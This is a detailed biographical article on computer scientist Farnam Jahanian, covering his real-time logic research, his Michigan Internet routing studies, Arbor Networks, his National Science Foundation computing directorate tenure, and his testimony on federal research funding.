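# Farnam Jahanian: Career from the University of Michigan and the National Science Foundation to the Presidency of Carnegie Mellon

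## Who is Farnam Jahanian, and how was he trained?

Farnam Jahanian (born 1961 in Tehran) is an Iranian-American computer scientist and the tenth president of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), a private research university in Pittsburgh. He has held the office since March 2018 and is now in his second five-year term. He spent most of his research career at the University of Michigan, where he studied how Internet routing fails and co-founded Arbor Networks, a network security company based on that work. From 2011 to 2014 he ran the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds a large share of the country's university research. The National Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 2026.

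| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1989–1993 | Research staff member, IBM Thomas J. Watson Research Center |
| 1993–2014 | Faculty member, University of Michigan |
| 1997–2000 | Director, Software Systems Laboratory, Michigan |
| 2001–2010 | Arbor Networks: co-founder, president and chief scientist until 2004, chairman until 2010 |
| 2007–2011 | Chair, Computer Science and Engineering, Michigan |
| February 2011–2014 | Assistant director for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), NSF |
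| September 2014–2015 | Vice president for research, CMU |
| May 2015–June 2017 | Provost, CMU |
| July 2017–February 2018 | Interim president, CMU |
| March 2018–present | President, CMU |

Most of these dates come from Carnegie Mellon University, whose long official biography has the fullest list of his posts. The exact months for his time there come from the university's *Farnam Jahanian Timeline and Biography* (2018) and its press release announcing his hiring, *CMU Selects Farnam Jahanian, Accomplished Scientist and Successful Entrepreneur* (2014). A university's account of its own president is promotional writing, but dates are the hardest part to embellish, and outside notices confirm some of them. *NSF Appoints New CISE Head and Senior Staff* (2010), from the Computing Research Association, lists him at Michigan from 1993, as chair from 2007, and at the NSF from February 1, 2011.

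A department chair is a professor who runs a department for a few years, handling its hiring, budget and teaching, and then usually returns to being a regular professor. An NSF assistant director heads a directorate, the part of the agency that funds a group of related sciences. A provost is a university's chief academic officer, responsible for its schools, faculty and academic planning. The president is the chief executive and answers to the board of trustees, which appoints the president.

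### From Tehran to Austin

Jahanian came to the United States in 1977, aged 16, and finished high school in San Antonio, Texas. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at San Antonio in 1982, then a master's (1987) and a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. His doctoral adviser was Aloysius Mok, who worked on real-time systems. The paper that began their joint research came out in 1986, a year before Jahanian received his master's.

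Bibliographies date Jahanian's doctoral thesis to 1988, but the degree is usually dated to 1989. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Farnam Jahanian*, an entry in a database of doctoral advisers and their students, also gives 1989 and lists Mok as his adviser, but it names Carnegie Mellon as the university. That is a mistake, presumably a confusion with his present employer, and it makes the entry weak evidence for the year. The University of Texas at Austin's *Farnam Jahanian*, a page of department news, lists him as an alumnus with a doctorate in computer science from Austin and notes that Mok hosted him there as a distinguished speaker in 2013. Universities often confer a doctorate some months after the student submits the thesis, and he started at IBM in 1989, so he probably finished the thesis in 1988 and received the degree in 1989.

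### Proving that a system meets its deadlines

Jahanian first researched real-time systems, which are computer systems that must produce correct answers on time. A standard example is the controller of a railway crossing, which fails if it lowers the gate ten seconds after the train has passed. Engineers can test such a system, but testing covers only the runs they try. Jahanian and Mok wanted a proof that would cover every run the specification allows.

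The logics then in use were poorly suited to this. Temporal logic, the obvious candidate, can express that whenever a train is in the crossing, the gate will eventually close. The University of Washington course notes *4.2 Propositional, Predicate, and Temporal Logics* point out that temporal logic handles the order of events but has no direct way to limit how long "eventually" may take.

Jahanian and Mok (1986), in *Safety analysis of timing properties in real-time systems*, filled the gap with what they called real-time logic, or RTL. It is ordinary predicate logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists") plus a new function, @(E, i), which gives the time at which event E happens for the ith time. Times are whole numbers. If a button goes down at times 16, 23 and 24, and the count starts from zero, then @(button, 0) = 16, @(button, 1) = 23 and @(button, 2) = 24. An action that takes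 a while gets two events, one for its start and one for its end. Deadlines, minimum delays and rules that two actions must never overlap can then be written as inequalities between times.

The lecture notes *Axiomatic Formal Methods in Real-Time System Design* contain an example small enough to work by hand. Pressing a button sets off an action called SAMPLE, which takes a reading. SAMPLE needs at least 20 seconds, and it must be finished within 30 seconds of the press. Write p for the time of a press, s and e for the start and end of the SAMPLE that goes with it, and d for the time when the reading appears on a display. The specification is then three inequalities, which hold for every press:

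- p ≤ s (SAMPLE does not start before the press)
- s + 20 ≤ e (SAMPLE takes at least 20 seconds)
- e ≤ p + 30 (SAMPLE ends within 30 seconds of the press)

The safety claim is that if the display comes on within 10 seconds after SAMPLE ends, it comes on within 40 seconds after the press.

Suppose the claim is false. Then for some press at time p, the display keeps to its 10-second window but comes on either too late, at p + 41 or after (times are in whole seconds), or too early, at p or before. Take p = 100. In the late case, the display comes on at 141 or after. But SAMPLE ended by 130 and the display followed within 10 seconds, so it came on by 140. In the early case, the display comes on by 100. But SAMPLE started no earlier than 100, so it ended no earlier than 120, and the display came on after that. Both cases are impossible, and the same argument works for any press time, so the claim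 holds for every press.

Doing this by hand is tedious for a system with hundreds of events. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach for Timing Analysis and its Implementation* (Jahanian and Mok, 1987) gives a procedure that a computer can run for a restricted class of RTL formulas. It represents each event time as a dot and each inequality as an arrow, labeled with the smallest gap the inequality allows. A deadline becomes a negative gap, because "e is at most p + 30" is the same as "p is at least e − 30", so the arrow from e to p carries −30. If the labels around any loop of arrows add up to a positive number, the inequalities contradict each other, because some event would have to happen later than itself. In the late case above, the loop runs from press to display (41), back to the end of SAMPLE (−10) and back to press (−30), for a total of +1. The early case gives +20. The algorithm finds such loops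 by removing dots one at a time and merging the arrows that met there.

The same sum also shows whether the specification can be met at all. The specification's own loop is 0 + 20 − 30 = −10, so it can be met with ten seconds to spare. If the deadline were 15 seconds instead of 30, the total would be +5, and the specification would be impossible to meet.

The 1986 paper distinguishes three possible results for a safety claim, and the example produces each of them as the time limit changes. With a limit of 40 seconds, the claim is a theorem. With a limit of 39, it is not, because the specification allows a run with the press at 100, SAMPLE from 100 to 130 and the display at 140, which takes 40 seconds. Other runs satisfy the 39-second limit, so the designer needs to add a constraint to guarantee it. With a limit of 15, no run can satisfy the claim, because the reading alone takes 20 seconds.

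The proof is about the specification, so if SAMPLE takes 45 seconds on the actual hardware, the theorem still holds but the display is late. Somebody still has to establish the numbers that go into the specification. There are also mathematical limits. Konur (2010), in *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, a survey of the field, notes that full RTL is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every formula, and that the general decision procedures for it are not practical. This is why the restriction in the 1987 paper matters. Konur also complains that formulas which mention clock times explicitly get hard to read. Requiring an action to fall inside a window after an event already takes three quantified variables.

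The thesis seems intended to address both problems. The dissertation abstract *Timing properties in real-time systems*, which matches his in subject and method, covers RTL and then introduces Modechart, a specification language in which the engineer describes a system as a set of modes that can be nested. Two modes at the same level are either in series, so that the system moves from one to the other, or in parallel, so that it is in both at once. For the railway crossing, "gate open" and "gate closing" would be in series, and the train detector would run in parallel with them. Delays and deadlines attach to the moves between modes. Each chart translates into RTL formulas, so the engineer can draw the system and let the prover handle the inequalities. According to Konur, the restructuring led to a decision procedure that always finishes but takes exponential time in the worst case.

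Jahanian continued this work for years. Jahanian and Stuart (1988), in *A Method for Verifying Properties of Modechart Specifications*, presented the verification work at the main IEEE conference on real-time systems that December. The journal account of the language, Jahanian and Mok (1994), in *Modechart*, appeared only after he had moved to Michigan. RTL has lasted as a teaching subject. Hussain (2022), in *Readle*, used it to specify requirements for neural networks on small devices, such as those in cars, as a project for a real-time systems course at the University of Houston. This course project is not evidence that industry uses RTL.

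### IBM and the Michigan posts

In 1989 Jahanian joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York. The University of Michigan's announcement of his NSF appointment describes him as a research staff member there, while Carnegie Mellon's biography lists "research and management positions". He stayed in the same field and represented IBM on the program committee of a workshop on real-time computing, alongside academics from Europe and the United States.

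He moved to Michigan in 1993, and in 1995 won an NSF CAREER award, a grant for promising junior faculty. Around this time, his use of RTL shifted from proving timing rules in advance to checking them while a program runs. The Washington course notes credit him and his co-authors with a 1994 system that does this for distributed programs. In the notes' traffic light example, each time an ambulance reaches the junction, the program checks that its warning signal arrived at least five seconds before. Monitoring live systems is closer than theorem proving to the Internet measurements he became known for, though the similarity is not enough to conclude that one led to the other.

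From 1997 to 2000 he directed the Software Systems Laboratory, a research group within the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS). He later held the Edward S. Davidson Collegiate Professorship, a named senior professorship with no administrative duties. He also held a chairmanship that did involve administrative duties, but accounts differ on exactly what he chaired.

Jahanian chaired the computer science half of Michigan's EECS department from 2007 to 2011, though some sources say he chaired all of it. *Electrical Engineering & Computer Science Chairs*, a list on a site about the university's history, shows one person at a time heading EECS until 2007. It then lists Brian Gilchrist and Jahanian as co-chairs, Gilchrist for electrical engineering and Jahanian for computer science, and by 2008 it gives Jahanian's title as chair of the Division of Computer Science and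 Engineering. The best evidence is a letter in the University of Michigan's *EECS News* (2009), which he signed as chair of that division alongside Khalil Najafi, chair of the Electrical and Computer Engineering Division.

The mistake is understandable. The same letter runs under the heading "From the Chairs of EECS". Michigan's NSF announcement lists him as a professor of electrical engineering and computer science and states that he had served "as chair" since 2007, without naming the unit. Journalists and professional bodies also tended to call the division a department. The history list places the computer scientist Martha Pollack, with no date, between Jahanian's entries for 2007 and 2008, but every other source shows him in the post without a break.

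The clearest change in those years was having two chairs instead of one. It is unclear whether he pushed for this arrangement or inherited it. The 2009 newsletter reports eight new faculty members across EECS for 2009–2010, about half of them in computing subjects such as web research, wireless sensing and computational physiology. There were also a new class in programming mobile and web apps and new programs with local schools to improve their computer science teaching. It is hard to say how much of the growth was his doing, because department newsletters are meant to report good news and this one covers both divisions.

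On October 4, 2010, the NSF named Jahanian to succeed Jeannette Wing as head of its computing directorate (Gianchandani, 2010, *Farnam Jahanian to be CISE AD*). He gave up his chairmanship at Michigan but stayed on the faculty. The NSF paid his salary, and the university expected him back when the appointment ended (Bomey, *Ann Arbor network security executive accepts position at National Science Foundation*). Marios Papaefthymiou took over the division in 2011. A biography from a conference at George Washington University that year still lists Jahanian as on leave from Michigan. He did not return, and moved from the NSF to Carnegie Mellon in September 2014.

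## What did his Michigan research find, and how did it lead to Arbor Networks?

At Michigan, Jahanian and his students measured how Internet routing behaved in practice, which few researchers had done. They found that most routing messages were useless and that the network took minutes to recover from a failure. A related project on network attacks became Arbor Networks.

### Announcements, withdrawals and paths

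The Internet is made up of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks run by one organization, such as an Internet provider or a university. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each route leads to a prefix, a block of Internet addresses that routers handle as one unit.

BGP has two basic messages. An announcement means the sender can reach a prefix, and it lists the autonomous systems on the way there. A withdrawal means the sender can no longer reach the prefix. Suppose a university is autonomous system 10. It announces its prefix to its provider, system 20, with the path "10". The provider adds its own number and announces the path "20 10" to its neighbors. If system 20 later receives a path that contains 20, it discards that path, because traffic sent along it would go in a circle. When a router has several paths, it usually takes the one that crosses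 the fewest autonomous systems, though operators can set other rules.

Routers send these messages only when something changes, so a stable Internet should produce few of them.

### Millions of redundant updates

*Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1997) found far more. Jahanian wrote it with Craig Labovitz and Robert Malan, who were graduate students at the time, and a fuller journal version appeared under the same title (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1998). The three logged BGP messages for nine months at five US exchange points, where Internet providers connect their networks to one another. Their logging machines exchanged routes with more than 90% of the providers at each site.

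The Internet then had about 45,000 prefixes and 1,300 autonomous systems. Routers at its core exchanged three to six million updates a day, or an average of 125 per network, according to the paper. On one day the machines recorded 30 million updates in six hours and then failed, so the true total may have been higher. By the paper's count, about 99% of the routing information was redundant.

Most of it consisted of repeated withdrawals. On February 1, 1997, one provider announced 259 prefixes but sent 2.4 million withdrawals for 14,112 prefixes, about 170 each. Most such withdrawals came from autonomous systems that had never announced the prefix.

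This was possible because one manufacturer's routers kept no record of what they had sent to their neighbors. When a route disappeared, these routers sent a withdrawal to every neighbor, including those that had never received an announcement of the route. The design saved memory and complied with the BGP standard. After the group first presented its results, the manufacturer changed the software to keep a partial record.

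The missing records alone should have added at most one withdrawal per neighbor for each real change, but the same withdrawals appeared in the logs over and over, typically 30 or 60 seconds apart. Labovitz and colleagues suspected a timer that made some routers send their updates at fixed 30-second intervals. If a route went down, came back and went down again within one interval, a router with no record would send another withdrawal at the end of that interval. They also listed faulty clocks on leased lines and badly configured links between routing protocols as possible causes.

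*Origins of Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1999) extended the data to 28 months and confirmed by experiment that the missing records caused redundant withdrawals and the fixed timers caused the regular spacing. The volume of updates had fallen about tenfold since April 1997, mostly because there were fewer redundant withdrawals. The group's 2001 paper on convergence gives the drop as "several orders of magnitude", but tenfold is the better figure because it comes from the study that measured the drop. The error may come from the 1999 abstract, which uses the same phrase for how far the original traffic had exceeded expectations.

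The software change removed messages but did not necessarily make the underlying routes more stable. Redundant announcements still made up most of the traffic in 1998, and the daily number of announcements had almost doubled over the 28 months.

It is also unclear how much harm the redundant messages did. Routers quickly discarded most of them, but in tests, 300 a second were enough to crash a widely used high-end router. Genuine route changes were more dangerous, because an overloaded router could be too slow to send the regular signals showing it was working. Its neighbors would then treat it as failed and announce new routes, and the extra messages could overload more routers. Labovitz and colleagues reported that several such "route flap storms" had caused long outages for several million customers in the previous year.

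The researchers originally aimed to model genuine instability well enough to judge the remedies then in use, such as ignoring routes that change too often. They acknowledged in the paper that they had failed because the redundant messages swamped everything else.

### Why a failed route took minutes to replace

The next study was about convergence, the process by which routers settle on a consistent set of routes after a change or failure. Many organizations buy connections from two providers so that traffic can switch to the second if the first fails. An earlier report, based on users' impressions, gave the switching time as 30 seconds or less.

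Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues tested this by deliberately causing failures (*Delayed Internet Routing Convergence*, 2001, the journal version of a 2000 conference paper). Over two years, they injected more than 250,000 faults into the routing of five large providers. They did this by announcing and withdrawing prefixes that belonged to the research project, so other people's traffic kept its normal routes. Switching to a backup path took three minutes on average and sometimes caused fluctuations that lasted fifteen minutes.

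New routes spread much faster than failures. About 70% of new or improved routes settled within 90 seconds, compared with 5% of lost routes and switches to a longer backup. To see what users would experience, the group sent test packets to 100 websites once a second. Packet loss was normally below 1%. It rose about thirtyfold after a switch to a backup route, and most of the increase disappeared within a few minutes.

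A small example in the paper shows why networks are slow to adjust to a failure. Networks A, B and C all connect directly to a destination R and to one another. Each also stores two backup paths to R, one through each of the other two, and then R disappears.

1. Each network switches to a backup: A to the path B–R, B to A–R, and C to A–R. All of these are outdated, since the neighbor has lost R too. The networks announce their new paths, which are A–B–R, B–A–R and C–A–R.
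2. A receives B–A–R and C–A–R. Both contain A, so it discards them. It has no path left and sends withdrawals.
3. B discards A–B–R for the same reason but accepts C–A–R. After A's withdrawal, C has only B–A–R. B and C now announce B–C–A–R and C–B–A–R to each other.
4. Each finds itself in the path it has just received, discards it and sends withdrawals. Only now do all three networks treat R as unreachable.

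The loop check catches only paths that contain the receiving network. Nothing in the message C–A–R marks it as outdated, so B uses it. The paper works through the messages one at a time, and its full example takes 48 steps.

The number of outdated paths available grows very fast. With three fully connected networks, each has five possible paths to R, and with ten, each has 986,410. In the worst case BGP tries every path, so the work grows factorially with the number of autonomous systems. This theoretical result requires every autonomous system to connect directly to every other and the messages to arrive in the least helpful order, and the paper calls it unlikely in practice.

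The delays on the real Internet came mostly from a timer. Routers wait about 30 seconds between successive announcements to the same neighbor. The wait lets a router process all the incoming paths before it announces its next choice, which avoids most of the factorial explosion, but each round of outdated paths then adds about 30 seconds. The measurements fit this explanation. Providers that tried longer paths after a failure took longer to settle. Geographic distance made no difference, and a national provider in Japan settled faster than one in Canada. Time of day made no difference either, though congestion should have made the delays worse at busy hours.

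Labovitz and colleagues proposed checking for loops before sending as well as after receiving. In step 3, B would find C in the path B–C–A–R before announcing it to C, and would send a withdrawal instead. The BGP standard exempts withdrawals from the timer, so C would receive it immediately. In simulations, this brought convergence down to a single 30-second round. At least one manufacturer agreed to add the check. But at least one also applied the timer to withdrawals, which cancels much of the benefit. It did so because a router that withdraws a route too quickly can cut off customers when a backup exists elsewhere in the same provider's network.

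A decade after the first paper, *BGP Routing Dynamics Revisited* (Li, Guidero and colleagues, 2007) compared the state of BGP with the earlier findings.

### Detecting and tracing attacks

From 1999 to 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for a Michigan project called Lighthouse. The project's final report, *Detecting and Surviving Large-Scale Network Infrastructure Attacks* (Jahanian, 2005), includes the convergence study and several security tools. The most important tool was a system for dealing with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine or network with traffic so that legitimate users cannot reach it. In February 2000, such attacks blocked access to Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN for hours.

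These attacks are hard to trace because the traffic comes from many hijacked computers and the attacker can forge the return address on every packet. Forgery does not change which routers the traffic passes through, so the Michigan system used that information. It collected the summaries that commercial routers could already report of the traffic crossing each of their connections, built a profile of normal traffic in each part of the network, and flagged large departures from it. It also looked for known attack patterns.

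Once a central controller found an attack, it compared reports from different routers to trace the source. Suppose a flood reaches a web server through router 3, and the same abnormal traffic appears on the links from router 1 to router 2 and from router 2 to router 3. The attack then entered the provider's network at or before router 1, regardless of the source addresses in the packets. A separate protocol let neighboring providers share this information and continue the trace. Finally, the system recommended filters, and an engineer decided whether to apply them near the point of entry.

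The group demonstrated the system on a working provider's network in the summer of 2000. Merit Network, which ran Michigan's statewide research and education network, gave the project access to a live network, and Jahanian credits much of the project's later success to design decisions made there. The report explains the design clearly but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the attack system, so it is hard to judge how well that system worked. Jahanian was Arbor's chairman when the report came out, so its description of Arbor as the market leader, with "unmatched market penetration", is in effect the company's description of itself.

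### Arbor Networks

Jahanian and Malan founded Arbor Networks in 2000. Huang (2010), in *Arbor Networks Acquisition Is a Tale of Two Cities*, a report for the business news site Xconomy, dates both the founding and the first investment to that year, as does the company's current owner for the founding. The final DARPA report describes the company as "launched in 2001", and Carnegie Mellon's dates for his posts at Arbor also start in 2001. The later date probably refers to the commercial launch, since the DARPA report separately dates the commercialization of the attack tool to 2001.

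Battery Ventures, an investment firm, and Cisco Systems, a maker of routers, led the first funding round. Thomas Weisel Venture Partners led a second in 2002. According to Huang, the two rounds raised about $33 million and were the only outside funding the company took. Arbor put its headquarters in the Boston area, and most of the engineers stayed in Ann Arbor. Jahanian said Michigan had the engineers, but the company needed an office on one of the coasts to recruit experienced executives.

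Arbor's product, Peakflow, was a commercial version of the Michigan system. By the end of 2003, according to the DARPA report, the Department of Defense and more than 20 North American network providers used technology based on the research. Arbor's customers and partners later included AT&T, Verizon, British Telecom and Yahoo. The original system only recommended filters, but the company later added equipment that removed attack traffic itself. Bomey (2010), in *University of Michigan spinoff Arbor Networks sold to Tektronix Communications*, reported that Arbor's software monitored traffic on more than 70% of the world's Internet providers. He gives no source for the figure, which probably came from the company.

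Jahanian was Arbor's president until 2004 and then its chairman, while remaining a Michigan professor. In August 2010, Tektronix Communications, part of the industrial conglomerate Danaher, announced that it would buy Arbor (*Tektronix To Acquire Arbor Networks*, 2010). Arbor had 275 employees, about 90 of them in Ann Arbor. Jahanian left with the sale, two months before the NSF announced his appointment, and Malan stayed as chief technology officer. The University of Michigan owned a stake in Arbor, and Bomey reported that its share of the proceeds would go back into research. These accounts don't give the sale price, so they don't show how much the founders, the investors or the university made.

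Arbor became part of NetScout, a network monitoring company, in 2015. NetScout's *25 Years of Arbor (Networks) Innovation & DDoS Protection* counts more than 500 Internet providers and 3,000 other organizations as customers for the Arbor products. This is marketing material, but it shows that the product line is still on sale after 25 years.

Accounts differ on whose research the company was built on. Carnegie Mellon's biography of Jahanian credits his. *Rob Malan*, a speaker biography from the security industry's RSA Conference, states that Malan's thesis "formed the basis for Arbor Networks' technology" and calls him the author of the company's patents. Each biography promotes its own subject. Xconomy and NETSCOUT credit both men, which is the most plausible version because Malan was Jahanian's doctoral student, and his thesis could easily have been part of a research program Jahanian led.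 The DARPA report lists four patent filings from the project but does not name the inventors.

Malan probably did more of the detailed technical work, while Jahanian led the funded project and then ran the company in its early years. David Munson, Michigan's dean of engineering, told Huang that Jahanian "was instrumental in building Arbor Networks". Labovitz, the first author of all the routing papers, and Abha Ahuja, a co-author of the convergence study, were also at Arbor by 2001. Dug Song, Arbor's security architect from 2000 to 2007, said the company survived after the telecom crash because it had a group of very good programmers who worked faster than the competition.

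### Research honors

Jahanian kept publishing with Labovitz while serving as Arbor's chairman. In the 2010 paper "Internet Inter-Domain Traffic", they and three co-authors found that Internet traffic was becoming concentrated in a few very large companies, which they called "hypergiants", and that this was changing how networks connected to one another. ACM SIGCOMM, the main professional society for computer networking research, gave the paper a Test of Time Award in 2021 for its lasting effect on how researchers measure and model the Internet.

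Carnegie Mellon's biography also lists a 2008 Test of Time Award for his work on routing stability and convergence. The award is for papers published 10 to 12 years earlier. If the same rule applied in 2008, "Internet Routing Instability" won, since the convergence paper was only eight years old.

The National Academy of Engineering elected Jahanian in February 2026, in a class of 130 US and 28 international members. UT Austin News' *6 Longhorns Elected to the National Academy of Engineering* (2026) credits him with helping to make the global Internet more stable and secure. The best direct evidence on stability is the tenfold fall in routing updates. IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Farnam Jahanian Elected to National Academy of Engineering’s 2026 Class* says he was elected for work in distributed computing, network security and network protocols. Carnegie Mellon University's *Cagan, Jahanian,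 Pitel Elected to National Academy of Engineering* lists much the same fields. All three sources come from institutions with ties to him, including the IFIP group, a dependable-computing research group he once helped to lead. Neither university's announcement quotes the academy's official citation.

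## What did he do at the National Science Foundation, and what has he argued about research and AI?

From February 2011, Jahanian ran CISE, the NSF directorate that funds computing research. The NSF supplies about 82% of federal funding for basic research in computer science at universities, according to *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of its 2014 budget request. In its announcement of his appointment, quoted by CRA, the NSF praised him for pairing university research with private industry, as he had at Arbor Networks. He left after three and a half years for Carnegie Mellon, which announced the move in April 2014.

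### How much money CISE had

CISE pays for research on algorithms, computer systems, networks, robotics and artificial intelligence. Its grants range from awards for a single professor to awards of up to $10 million for a large team. When the National Science Foundation reorganized in fiscal year 2013, CISE also took over cyberinfrastructure, meaning the supercomputers, data systems and networks that scientists in every field share.

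That reorganization explains why accounts of his budget differ so much. An NSF biography from early 2013 puts it at over $600 million. Carnegie Mellon put it at over $890 million when it hired him, and at more than $900 million in its current biography of him.

| Fiscal year | CISE without cyberinfrastructure | CISE with cyberinfrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about $618 million | not available |
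| 2012 | $653 million | $937 million |
| 2013 | $651 million | $858 million |
| 2014 | $681 million | $893 million |

The 2011 figure comes from the biography attached to his testimony that year, *Protecting Information in the Digital Age* (Jahanian, 2011). The other figures are the amounts the NSF actually committed, as reported in its budget requests for 2014, 2015 and 2016. The $937 million for 2012 includes money for an office that was not yet part of CISE and about $72 million that the NSF had recovered from earlier commitments. Without the recovered money, the total is $865 million.

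The figure "over $890 million" is right for his last year, but "more than $900 million" is right only for 2012, and only on a generous count. Most of the budget's apparent growth came from the reorganization. Excluding cyberinfrastructure, the budget rose about 10% in three years, before adjusting for inflation.

The head of CISE has limited control over the directorate's total budget. In February 2012, Jahanian wrote to computing researchers that the president was requesting $709.7 million for CISE for fiscal year 2013, an increase of 8.6% (Gianchandani, 2012, *CISE AD Issues Letter to Community on FY 13 Budget Rollout*). CISE received about $651 million, measured the same way, which was slightly less than the year before.

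Researchers propose projects and outside experts review the proposals, so the head does not pick projects one by one. Jahanian told Congress that the NSF preferred to "cast a wide net" rather than prescribe an agenda. The head mostly influences which programs to start or expand and which partners to bring in. In a March 2014 letter, published in *CISE AD Issues Letter to Community on FY 15 Budget Rollout* (Steed, 2014), Jahanian planned more money for big data and early-career researchers and steady funding for the program for large teams. The post is also temporary, and his arrangement with Michigan was common, as Princeton University's *Princeton computer scientist to lead NSF directorate* explains about a later head.

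### The main programs of 2011–2014

President Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative in June 2011. It funds research on robots that work alongside people, called "co-robots", and on the robots' social and economic effects. CISE led it for the NSF, with NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Agriculture as partners. CISE put in $13.5 million in 2012 and asked for $21.5 million for 2014.

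CISE also led Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, but Jahanian inherited much of it. When he arrived, the directorate already had a cybersecurity program called Trustworthy Computing, with $55 million for 2011. The new program replaced it in fiscal 2012, with similar funding from CISE ($58.9 million) but a wider scope. Four other NSF directorates joined, and the program covered economics, human behavior, education and putting research into practice, as well as technical defenses. CISE asked for $75 million for 2014.

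The National Big Data Research and Development Initiative is harder to credit to any one agency. In his testimony to two House subcommittees, *Next Generation Computing and Big Data Analytics* (Jahanian, 2013), Jahanian said the White House science office led the initiative, which the administration launched on March 29, 2012. CISE's main part was a grant program that the NSF ran jointly with NIH. The two agencies received more than 450 proposals and announced the first awards, worth nearly $15 million, in October 2012.

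In June 2012, the White House launched US Ignite, a public-private partnership to encourage applications for gigabit-per-second networks, which were far faster than most home connections at the time. CISE supplied test networks on university campuses, building on GENI, an experimental network that the NSF had funded before Jahanian arrived. The NSF does not list US Ignite among CISE's major investments, so its first-year cost is unclear.

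The Innovation Corps, or I-Corps, which began in 2011, has the most obvious connection to his own career. It gives researchers with NSF grants extra money and mentoring to find out whether their results could become a product that attracts outside investors. But it was an agency-wide program, and CISE contributed only about $2.6 million in 2012. The request for 2014 was $9 million, after the NSF had added regional training centers and support for local teams at universities.

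### Coordinating the other agencies

The head of CISE also co-chairs the White House subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government. Jahanian co-chaired it with George Strawn, who ran the program's coordination office (Strawn, 2011, *Statement of Dr. George O. Strawn*). Carnegie Mellon University puts the number of agencies at 17, while Jahanian's testimony put it at 14 in 2011 and 20 in 2013.

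The co-chairs do not control these agencies' budgets. Much of the work is finding out what each agency already funds and arranging joint programs. Before the Big Data initiative, for example, a NITRD group spent a year listing existing projects and starting to coordinate them. Agencies can also take over one another's projects. The NSF paid for the early years of DETER, a network for testing cyberattacks and defenses, and the Department of Homeland Security later took over all its funding.

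In 2015 the Computing Research Association gave Jahanian its Distinguished Service Award. The association represents university computing departments, many of which depend on CISE grants. The award is good evidence that the field liked having him in the job but weaker evidence that his programs worked.

### The case he made to Congress

In May 2011, Jahanian told two House subcommittees that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, so a system that is secure today may not be secure tomorrow. He argued that fixing known flaws is never enough and that the country also needs long-term research. He listed results of earlier research now in everyday use, including spam filters, the encryption behind online payments, and defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which were his own field. He also wanted researchers to build systems whose trustworthiness follows from proven assumptions,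 which is close to the aim of his doctoral work.

In his 2013 testimony, Jahanian put more emphasis on what computing could do for other fields. In one example, researchers used image analysis on hundreds of breast cancer biopsies. Among more than 6,000 cell features, they found a small set that predicted how long patients survived. The best predictors were in the tissue next to the tumor, where pathologists had not thought to look.

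He also credited a $10 million NSF award to the University of California, Berkeley, announced in March 2012, with producing Spark, a program for analyzing very large datasets. Spark became widely used, so it is a good example of publicly funded research producing something useful. But the Berkeley researchers had started it in 2009, so the award helped develop Spark rather than create it.

By April 15, 2021, when he testified to the full House Science Committee as Carnegie Mellon's president, he was arguing for a much larger program. Jahanian (2021), in *Reimagining our Innovation Future*, pointed out that federal spending on research and development had fallen from more than 2% of GDP in the late 1960s to just under 0.7%. Research alone, without development, had stayed at around 0.4%. He asked Congress to:

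- double federal research funding over the next several years
- create a new NSF directorate to turn research in areas such as AI and quantum computing into practical uses
- start a national "grand challenges" program with ambitious public goals
- build a shared national data system for researchers
- double the number of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering
- pay for training or college in exchange for public service, or for private work in poorer and rural areas
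- make it easier for foreign students with advanced degrees to stay in the country

Jahanian, who came from Iran as a teenager, called the last request personal. Under questioning, he suggested stamping a green card on the diplomas of foreign graduates in fields where the country needs people, according to the House Science Committee's official record, *Reimagining Our Innovation Future* (2023).

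The new directorate was the most contested idea on the list. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary who testified alongside Jahanian, worried that commercial goals would start to drive the NSF. In his written testimony, Jahanian called choosing between curiosity-driven and practical research a "false choice" because each feeds the other. At the hearing, he said Congress should give the NSF flexibility in how it organizes the work. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it doesn't remove Moniz's worry, because an agency has to choose when money is short, and practical projects are easier to defend to Congress. The NSF created a directorate of this kind in 2022. Jahanian can't take much of the credit, since leaders of both parties on the committee had already introduced a bill to expand the agency.

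Representative Dan Kildee asked how older industrial cities like Flint, Michigan, could share in the benefits. Jahanian acknowledged that new technology was widening the gap between places, and proposed investing around universities in many more regions, as Pittsburgh had done. He noted that more than 200 institutions each spend at least $50 million a year on research. But Pittsburgh may be hard to copy, and even there robotics employs relatively few people. By his figures, the city's 80 or so robotics companies employed just over 3,000 people, in a metropolitan area of more than two million.

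### Could companies pay for it instead?

Jahanian's own figures show that total US spending on research and development, public and private, has stayed between 2.4% and 2.7% of GDP for nearly half a century. Companies have made up for the fall in the government's share, so one could object that it isn't clear taxpayers need to spend more. Brookings' *The end of the endless frontier* (2025) describes a stronger version of this objection, that the private sector also does research more efficiently.

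He replies that companies mostly join in later, and gives self-driving cars as an example. Many people start the history of these cars in 2004, when the Defense Department's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. By then, universities had spent about 25 years on computer vision, laser sensing and obstacle avoidance, with money from federal agencies including the NSF, NASA and the Defense Department. Companies invested billions only after that.

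Norm Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, told the same hearing why companies hold back on research. When his company announced that it would spend more on research, investors sold their shares and the price fell 11% in four days. This is only one anecdote, but the reasoning is sound, because basic research takes a long time to pay off and much of the benefit goes to other companies.

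This is a good argument for some public funding, but it doesn't show that doubling it is right. A list of past successes leaves out failed projects and is little guide to what the next billion dollars would buy. Augustine and Moniz had better evidence on this. Augustine recalled that NIH had been funding only 17% of qualified proposals. Moniz said good proposals so far outnumbered the available grants that choosing among them was almost random. If that's true, the next proposals in line are probably about as good as the ones that were funded.

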